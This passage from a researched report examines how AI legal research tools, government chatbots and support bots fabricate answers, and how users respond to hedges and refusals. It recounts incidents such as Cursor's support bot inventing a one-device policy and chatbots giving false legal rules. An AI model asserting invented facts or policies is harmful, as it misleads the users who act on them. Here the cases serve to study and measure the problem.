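Thomson Reuters fairly objected that the first version of the Stanford study tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research product. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes the company's reply that Practical Law was not intended for researching cases and statutes. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, answered that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw product. The company then granted access, but the new result was worse. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that Westlaw fabricated answers about twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

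LexisNexis objected to the researchers' definition of hallucination, writing in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it promises real linked citations, not perfection. Magesh and colleagues reply that, on such a narrow reading, a product could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and still be free of hallucinations. Their definition is more useful to a lawyer, who needs the source to support the claim. But it also groups a slightly misapplied citation with an invented rule, though the two may do very different amounts of harm.

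The hardest objection to settle is about the choice of questions, because only the vendors know what their customers ask. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, wrote that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. He reported that internal tests on real customer questions found about 90% accuracy, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third settling disagreements. Magesh and colleagues reply that they chose difficult questions because lawyers most need research for those, and because they wanted to test whether retrieval had solved the problem as advertised. They say they never meant to estimate the rate for all legal questions.

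Both figures could be right if they cover different kinds of questions. If 90% of answers are right and the rest are wrong, using the product beats declining every question until *c* reaches 9, but with the audit's rates for Westlaw the limit is 1.3. Unusual questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the audit also found high rates of fabrication on general research questions. Thomson Reuters may also have graded more leniently.

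Dahn later raised the question of *c* directly in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), arguing that the debate had neglected how much harm errors cause and how useful an answer with an error can still be. A lawyer who reads the cited cases may catch the mistake and still save time. A person without a lawyer is less likely to catch it, and the same wrong answer then does much more harm.

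These results are for the products as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a new version just after the researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI, and both companies have kept changing their products since.

### A newer audit with a human baseline

In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published *VLAIR*, a study of legal research. The study tested ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions about US law and compared them with a group of lawyers. All four products scored above the lawyers and within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

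Alexi reports that its product had 80% accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers, and answered 99% of the questions. ChatGPT failed to answer about four times as often, which would be around 4% of the questions. If Alexi's accuracy is a share of all the questions, its product gave about 19 wrong answers per 100, and using it is better than declining every question as long as *c* is below about 4.2. These products therefore seem to be useful because they answer nearly every question. The two audits used different questions and grading rules, so their figures can't be compared to measure progress since 2024.

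How often a system should decline depends partly on how accurate the human alternative is. Suppose declining passes the question to a lawyer who is right 71% of the time and whose mistakes do as much harm as the system's. If we ignore the cost of the lawyer's time, the system should decline only when its own chance of being right is below 71%, whatever the value of *c*.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the largest vendors are missing from Vals AI's results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published. When vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published averages are probably higher than they would be for the whole market. The Stanford researchers got their figures for Lexis+ AI without asking LexisNexis, which is harder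 but avoids this bias.

### Singapore's test with the answer removed

Neither legal audit shows clearly what a product does when its documents lack the answer. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has a direct way of testing this. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, built a test from official material on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules. It works in four steps:

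1. Start from question-and-answer pairs, using published ones where they exist. Otherwise, a language model splits the documents into single facts and writes a pair from each.
2. Remove pairs that resemble each other, so that no pair gives away the answer to another.
3. Take one pair out of the knowledge base and ask its question.
4. Record whether the model declines. If it answers, compare the answer with the one removed.

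The researchers therefore know that the answer is absent and what it should have been. They ran 331 questions through GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The basic prompt asked for a citation, or "no citation" if no fact was relevant. The strict prompt told the model to answer only from the supplied text or else reply "I don't know". The table gives results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates. An answer is acceptable if it would lead the user to do substantially the same thing as the official answer would.

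| Prompt | What the model received | Declined | Acceptable answer | Mostly incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 2 | 24 | 75 |
| Basic | The whole remaining knowledge base | 27 | 19 | 54 |
| Basic | Five closest pairs | 40 | 18 | 42 |
| Basic | Five pairs found with HyDE | 39 | 14 | 47 |
| Strict | The whole remaining knowledge base | 49 | 13 | 38 |
| Strict | Five closest pairs | 61 | 13 | 26 |
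| Strict | Five pairs found with HyDE | 60 | 11 | 29 |

The best arrangement still gave a mostly incorrect answer to about a quarter of the questions. With five pairs, the strict prompt removed 16 wrong answers and 5 acceptable ones per 100, so it is the better prompt here if *c* is above about 0.3. The acceptable answers had no support in the knowledge base, and an agency might not want them.

Giving the model more text made it less likely to decline. Under the strict prompt, it declined 61% of the questions when given five pairs and 49% when given the whole knowledge base. None of the extra text contained the answer, so this supports the worry that a hospital that retrieves more passages to find a missing dose will get more fabricated doses.

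The test also compared how often the model declined or answered wrongly with and without HyDE, which searches with invented answers. The experiments on query expansion mostly lacked this comparison. HyDE hardly changed how often the model declined, but wrong answers rose by 5 per 100 with the basic prompt and 3 per 100 with the strict one. There was no difference with a third prompt, which presented the facts as someone's opinions. Chance could explain increases of this size, though a similar increase was enough to cancel the benefit of query expansion in the earlier pharmacy calculation.

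Results also varied by subject. With the strict prompt and five pairs, GPT-4o declined 84% of questions about driving rules but only 51% about pensions. About a third of all the pension questions received a mostly incorrect answer. Someone planning for retirement might act on such an answer without knowing that anything was missing.

Foo and colleagues then checked the answers with a version of Gemini that could search the web. It was almost always right when it marked an answer as false, but it marked only 21% of the mostly incorrect answers as false and accepted 59% of them as factual. A web check of that quality would let most fabricated policy answers through.

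The published results cover only questions whose answers the researchers had removed, so they do not show how many answerable questions the system would decline under the strict prompt. Removing similar pairs may also have made the test easier than real use, because it removed many pairs that resembled the question but did not answer it.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from about 80,000 pages of official British guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS) announced its release in the GOV.UK app in May 2026, after testing versions of the service for more than two years (*GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026).

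GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes the first pilot, for which GDS invited 1,000 users and had experts grade replies against the guidance. About 70% of users found the replies useful. The few fabricated answers mostly followed ambiguous or inappropriate questions, according to Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues*. CX Today's *The UK Government is Experimenting with GenAI Chatbots* reports that some questions went unanswered because the page the system needed was too long for it to process. Changing how the program splits pages could prevent this.

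Two later pilots were much larger, with over 10,000 users and 26,000 questions, as reported in Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. For the web pilot, GDS staff scored 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). Accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, which The Register's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve* attributes to newer models and GDS's work. The newer models also raised average response time to 10.7 seconds, which users found too slow.

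That improvement cut the share of inadequate answers by more than half, but an accuracy figure alone does not show whether coverage fell. One of the six criteria in GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) is groundedness, which requires replies to strictly follow the retrieved guidance. A grounded reply can still be incomplete.

Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a reply that omitted a threshold affecting the answer. The service did not ask for the information needed to tell whether the threshold applied. GDS has explained that replies which miss its accuracy standard are often partly correct rather than invented. But users can lose money by relying on a general rule without its exception, just as they could from an invented rule, and the link to a genuine government page makes the answer look safe.

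The GOV.UK name adds to that risk. GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users believed the answers had to be accurate because the information came from GOV.UK. GDS responded by explaining to people, before they start using the service, that it can make up answers.

*Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) compares Portugal's national gov.pt chatbot with a system built on Gervásio, a Portuguese model. Retrieval raised Gervásio's score on direct questions from 3.53 to 4.14, slightly above the gov.pt chatbot's 4.02. The paper also includes questions that chatbots should not answer, but these break rules of law, ethics or courtesy as well as being off-topic. The test therefore cannot show how well a chatbot declines when its sources lack the answer.

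### Three chatbots that gave out false rules

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal issued in February 2024. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and Air Canada refused the reduction.

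Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the reply and lost money. The airline pointed out that the reply linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88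 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The chatbot's reply linked to a page that stated the correct policy, so the answer was not missing. The error looks like a misreading, but this is uncertain because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have used replies that a person had written. The tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the technology, so the ruling is relevant to newer systems. However, it comes from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts. Magesh and colleagues cite the ruling as a warning that makers of legal AI products could also face claims.

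New York City's MyCity chatbot gave business owners false information about their legal duties. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer questions using its official business pages. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported that following some of the chatbot's answers would break the law. According to the chatbot, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could reject tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it unusable and announced plans to shut it down.

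The rules on tips, vouchers and cash were all in force and public, so it seems more likely that the chatbot failed to retrieve them or misread them than that its sources lacked the answer. However, a rule can be public without appearing on the pages a chatbot searches, and The Markup could see only the replies, not the passages the chatbot retrieved. A business owner who followed such a reply could have been fined, and workers and tenants would have been harmed without using the chatbot themselves.

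The clearest example of a missing answer comes from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. In April 2025 its users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to customer support, an AI system that signed itself "Sam" replied, falsely, that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. Other users read about the reply online, and some cancelled their subscriptions before a co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised and blamed the support bot. The logouts had apparently come from a change meant to improve security.

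No help page could have explained a fault that the company had not yet noticed. The right response was to pass the message to staff, which would also have alerted the company to the fault. It is not publicly known whether the bot searched any documents before it replied.

### Invented citations in court

Most recorded cases come from courts, because judges and opposing lawyers look up citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The error occurred because one of the lawyers had used ChatGPT as a legal database, but it was writing from parametric knowledge without any retrieval.

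In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 after finding false citations in their brief. A lawyer had prepared an outline with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, and colleagues had added it to the brief without checking it. The first two tools belong to Thomson Reuters and draw on legal databases. The public record does not show which tool produced which citation, so the case does not prove that a specialist product invented any of them.

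| Case | Did the organisation or tool have the right answer? | Most likely cause | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Yes, on a linked page | Misreading or a faulty script | Whether the chatbot used a language model |
| MyCity | Probably | Retrieval miss or misreading | Which passages the chatbot retrieved |
| Cursor | No, the policy did not exist | Absent answer | Whether the bot searched anything |
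| *Mata v. Avianca* | No, ChatGPT had no legal database | No retrieval | Little |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | Two of the three tools had access to real cases | Unknown | Which tool invented the citations |

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of such decisions. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, which downloaded the list two days later.

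The list is growing faster. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that it rose from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. That is just under three new cases a day, and the average from then until October 2026 was five a day.

The rise in daily cases does not mean that the tools are getting worse, because the list does not include the total number of filings that lawyers and others prepared with AI. If AI use in filings more than doubled while the daily number of cases rose by about three quarters, the share of those filings with a fabricated citation would have fallen. The count also depends on how carefully judges check citations and whether they mention the problem in a decision.

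Researchers have begun to estimate how many court documents are written with AI, which records of fabrication cases don't show. In November 2026, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, listed new work by Ho and colleagues that uses documented cases of fabrication to calibrate programs for detecting AI-written court documents. Ho's research found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties. With use that widespread, even a low rate of fabrication would steadily produce new cases.

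## User studies of refusals and uncertain answers

When the pharmacy's assistant declines to give a meropenem dose, the nurse still needs one and may phone a pharmacist, reword the question, ask a general chatbot or rely on memory. The value of declining depends on which of these the nurse does, although most of the earlier calculations gave it a fixed score of 0. A hedged answer such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to be 500 mg" helps only if the nurse treats the dose with more caution.

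### Hedged answers to medical questions

For *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment with 404 people in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people would know the answers to, and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. One of these groups saw answers without hedges. For the other two, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

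| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | Final answer correct | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and raised their accuracy by about 9 points, but also made them less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects on agreement, confidence and accuracy, and those effects could be due to chance.

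The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. People who saw first-person hedges were almost as accurate on answers without hedges (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). Seeing some hedges may therefore have made them more careful with all the answers.

Hedging did not stop people from following the AI's wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, 33.0% of people who saw its unhedged answers answered correctly, compared with 64.7% of those without AI. When it was right, 88.5% of people who saw its unhedged answers answered correctly, compared with 77.9% of those without AI. If people followed a more accurate AI equally often, its unhedged answers would improve their accuracy only if it was right more than about 75% of the time.

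In this experiment, the group without AI most resembles users of a system that declines every question. They reported doing their own internet search about 93% of the time, and they were faster and more accurate than the group with plain answers. Declining can therefore serve people well if they can look up the answer themselves, but a nurse who needs a hospital's own protocol can't find it on the open web.

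The experiment also shows why researchers should not rely only on what people say they did. Depending on the group, participants said in 64% to 72% of cases that they had based their answer on their own reading of the AI's linked sources, but they clicked a link in only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the links' titles as reading the sources.

### What readers infer from an explanation

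A language model's internal probabilities often give some indication of whether its answer is right, but its text may not convey this. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this gap with 301 participants and three models. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

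The researchers then calculated how often a correct answer received a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A pharmacy assistant could therefore make a doubtful dose more convincing by surrounding it with three paragraphs of accurate pharmacology.

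Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". In an analysis limited to cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' reliability better. But they did not choose more correct answers themselves, because few knew enough to improve on the model's choice. Hedges did raise participants' accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiment, possibly because participants could search the internet for the answer.

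The phrase that introduces an answer can strongly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every reported share is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

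By contrast, people who saw the first-person hedges in Kim and colleagues' study still gave the AI's answer 73% of the time. Those hedges came before a fluent paragraph with links, whereas the trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* used no real model output. The supporting text may largely cancel the effect of a short warning at the beginning.

### Satisfaction with refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared true answers, fabricated answers and refusals. Each of the 599 participants saw responses to 18 general questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four were refusals, and the rest were split evenly between true and fabricated answers. Some groups saw refusals with no reason given, while others were told that the system had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

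On a five-point scale, the reported differences imply average satisfaction of about 3.8 for true answers, 3.0 for fabricated ones and 1.4 for refusals. People preferred fabricated answers to refusals, even though they rated the fabricated answers as less accurate than true ones. A model trained on such ratings would learn to guess, much as Kalai and colleagues argue models do under right-or-wrong grading.

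When the system refused twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. A good explanation may therefore make an occasional refusal easier to accept, but not make up for frequent ones.

The low scores partly reflect the wording of the question, which asked how satisfied people were with "the AI's answer". A refusal contains no answer, so a low score is natural and does not show that people would abandon the system. Overall ratings of the system did not differ significantly between the groups, but among people who strongly dislike uncertainty, the system that never refused scored about 0.4 points higher than the systems that did refuse.

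Participants also did not rate the remaining answers as more accurate when the system sometimes refused. Those answers were in fact no more accurate, because half of them were fabricated in every group. The experiment therefore can't show whether users would learn to trust a system whose refusals made its other answers more reliable.

### Effects on users' later decisions

A refusal can also change how people treat the next answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), using eight personal finance decisions. For each decision, participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured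 how often people switched to the recommended option.

The analysis covered 455 people. The researchers classed the 115 who rated their own financial skill highest as experts. These people accepted advice 53.3% of the time after the AI had sometimes declined to give it, compared with 38.2% when it had always advised. Everyone else accepted advice 68.1% of the time after the AI had sometimes declined and 73.4% when it had always advised, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of declining varied with how skilled people believed they were, but the researchers found no such pattern for how accurate they actually were.

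Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to reduced mental effort, since experts reported less of it when the AI sometimes declined. Yet in their own analysis, reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of a difference of about 15. Disagreement with the AI could also have contributed, because when the AI declined for one group, it recommended that the other group choose a different good option, which was no use to someone who had already chosen well. The researchers tested whether such disagreement explained the result and found no sign that it did.

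Participants had learned that the AI would advise them when its input was likely to help, so its silence could suggest that they did not need help. A nurse who reads that the assistant found no dose has no such reassurance, so the result may not mean that experienced hospital staff tolerate refusals better than new staff.

A confident answer can also remove users' doubts. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to that advice almost stopped answering "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors made them more cautious, but they were still much less cautious than people without AI.

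Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier study that found a similar effect with unanswerable questions. An AI-generated persona made up answers to 52% of them, and users accepted the false answer in more than half of those cases. A nurse who accepts a made-up dose might not make the phone call that a refusal could prompt.

### What professionals do after a refusal

The most relevant evidence from use at work comes from AVA, a system that answers policy questions from World Bank reports and declines to answer when it finds too little support. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied its use by more than 2,200 people, most of them outside the World Bank, from May to August 2025.

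At first AVA had about 50 reports and declined 40% to 70% of questions. In July the team expanded the collection to more than 4,000 reports without changing the standard of evidence for an answer, and the refusal rate fell below 10%. Adding documents reduced refusals far more than most of the technical methods tested elsewhere, although the refusal rate does not measure whether the additional answers were correct.

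The researchers also interviewed 20 users, who described several responses to a refusal:

- Some reworded the question. One did so systematically until AVA produced an answer.
- Some treated the refusal as information. A researcher called "I don't know" half of the answer, because it could point to a gap in the research.
- Some went elsewhere. One used Perplexity, an AI search engine, and another said that repeated refusals would mean "I'm just going to go and use Google".

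Most of the 20 volunteers interviewed preferred a refusal to a speculative answer, though one found the phrase "I don't know" rude. The sample is too small to show how common each reaction is, and people who had stopped using the system because of refusals were probably less likely to volunteer.

Rewording the question, like repeated searching, gives the system another chance to fabricate an answer. Asking a general chatbot instead can also undo part of the benefit of declining. Suppose nurses ask a general chatbot a fifth of the 242 questions that the pharmacy's assistant declined, and half of its answers are wrong. That would add about 24 wrong answers, an eighth of the 192 that the check prevented.

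Among people who had used AVA, 24% reported using another AI service in the previous week, compared with 80% of a group still waiting for access. This suggests a system that sometimes declines to answer can still replace general chatbots for many tasks. However, the first group had chosen to use AVA, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

AVA's users also rated it more highly than the measured results would suggest. In the final survey, 82% of 118 users agreed that its insights were accurate and trustworthy, and 76% that it had improved their work. Yet people randomly offered access did not report saving significantly more time with AI than those who had to wait, and 73% of users never returned for a second session. Only 243 of the 2,212 people offered access were in the final analysis. Returning users reported larger time savings, but the evidence for this difference was weak.

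When a system declines to answer and refers the user to a person, the user may not ask that person. In one set of interviews, students trusted human tutors more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to asking a person (*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026)).

 A nurse may likewise trust the pharmacist most and still hesitate to phone at three in the morning.

Pharmacists also have limited time for such calls. Andrea Sikora, a critical-care pharmacist who now studies AI at the University of Colorado, came to the subject through work on how clinical pharmacists prevent medication errors despite heavy workloads. In *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, a profile of Sikora, DeBonis concludes that language models do not admit uncertainty by default but that developers can improve this. This is a practitioner's perspective, not a measurement, but it fits the experiments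 on prompts and training.

### From online experiments to a hospital ward

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public answering questions set by researchers, with no patient waiting. Professionals could behave differently. A nurse is accountable for the dose and may check it more carefully, but may also have less time. In Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a researcher named Lange argues that disagreeing with a fluent recommendation takes considerable effort during a busy shift, so the system should show its uncertainty.

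A session of 15 or 20 minutes also can't show which habits people form over months. Nurses might learn that the assistant's refusals are usually justified, or they might stop using it after a bad week. Too much advice can also make professionals stop using a system. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped considering AI recommendations because assessing them was too demanding.

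A hospital could study its own staff by randomly varying the wording of the assistant's refusals between shifts. It could then record whether nurses reword the question, open a protocol or phone a pharmacist, and how long they take to find the dose. With 242 refusals, it could estimate what share led to a phone call, accurate to within about 6 percentage points. The estimate would be less precise if a few nurses asked most of the questions. The hospital would also have to ask nurses about questions they typed into a chatbot on their own phones, because the assistant's logs would not include them.
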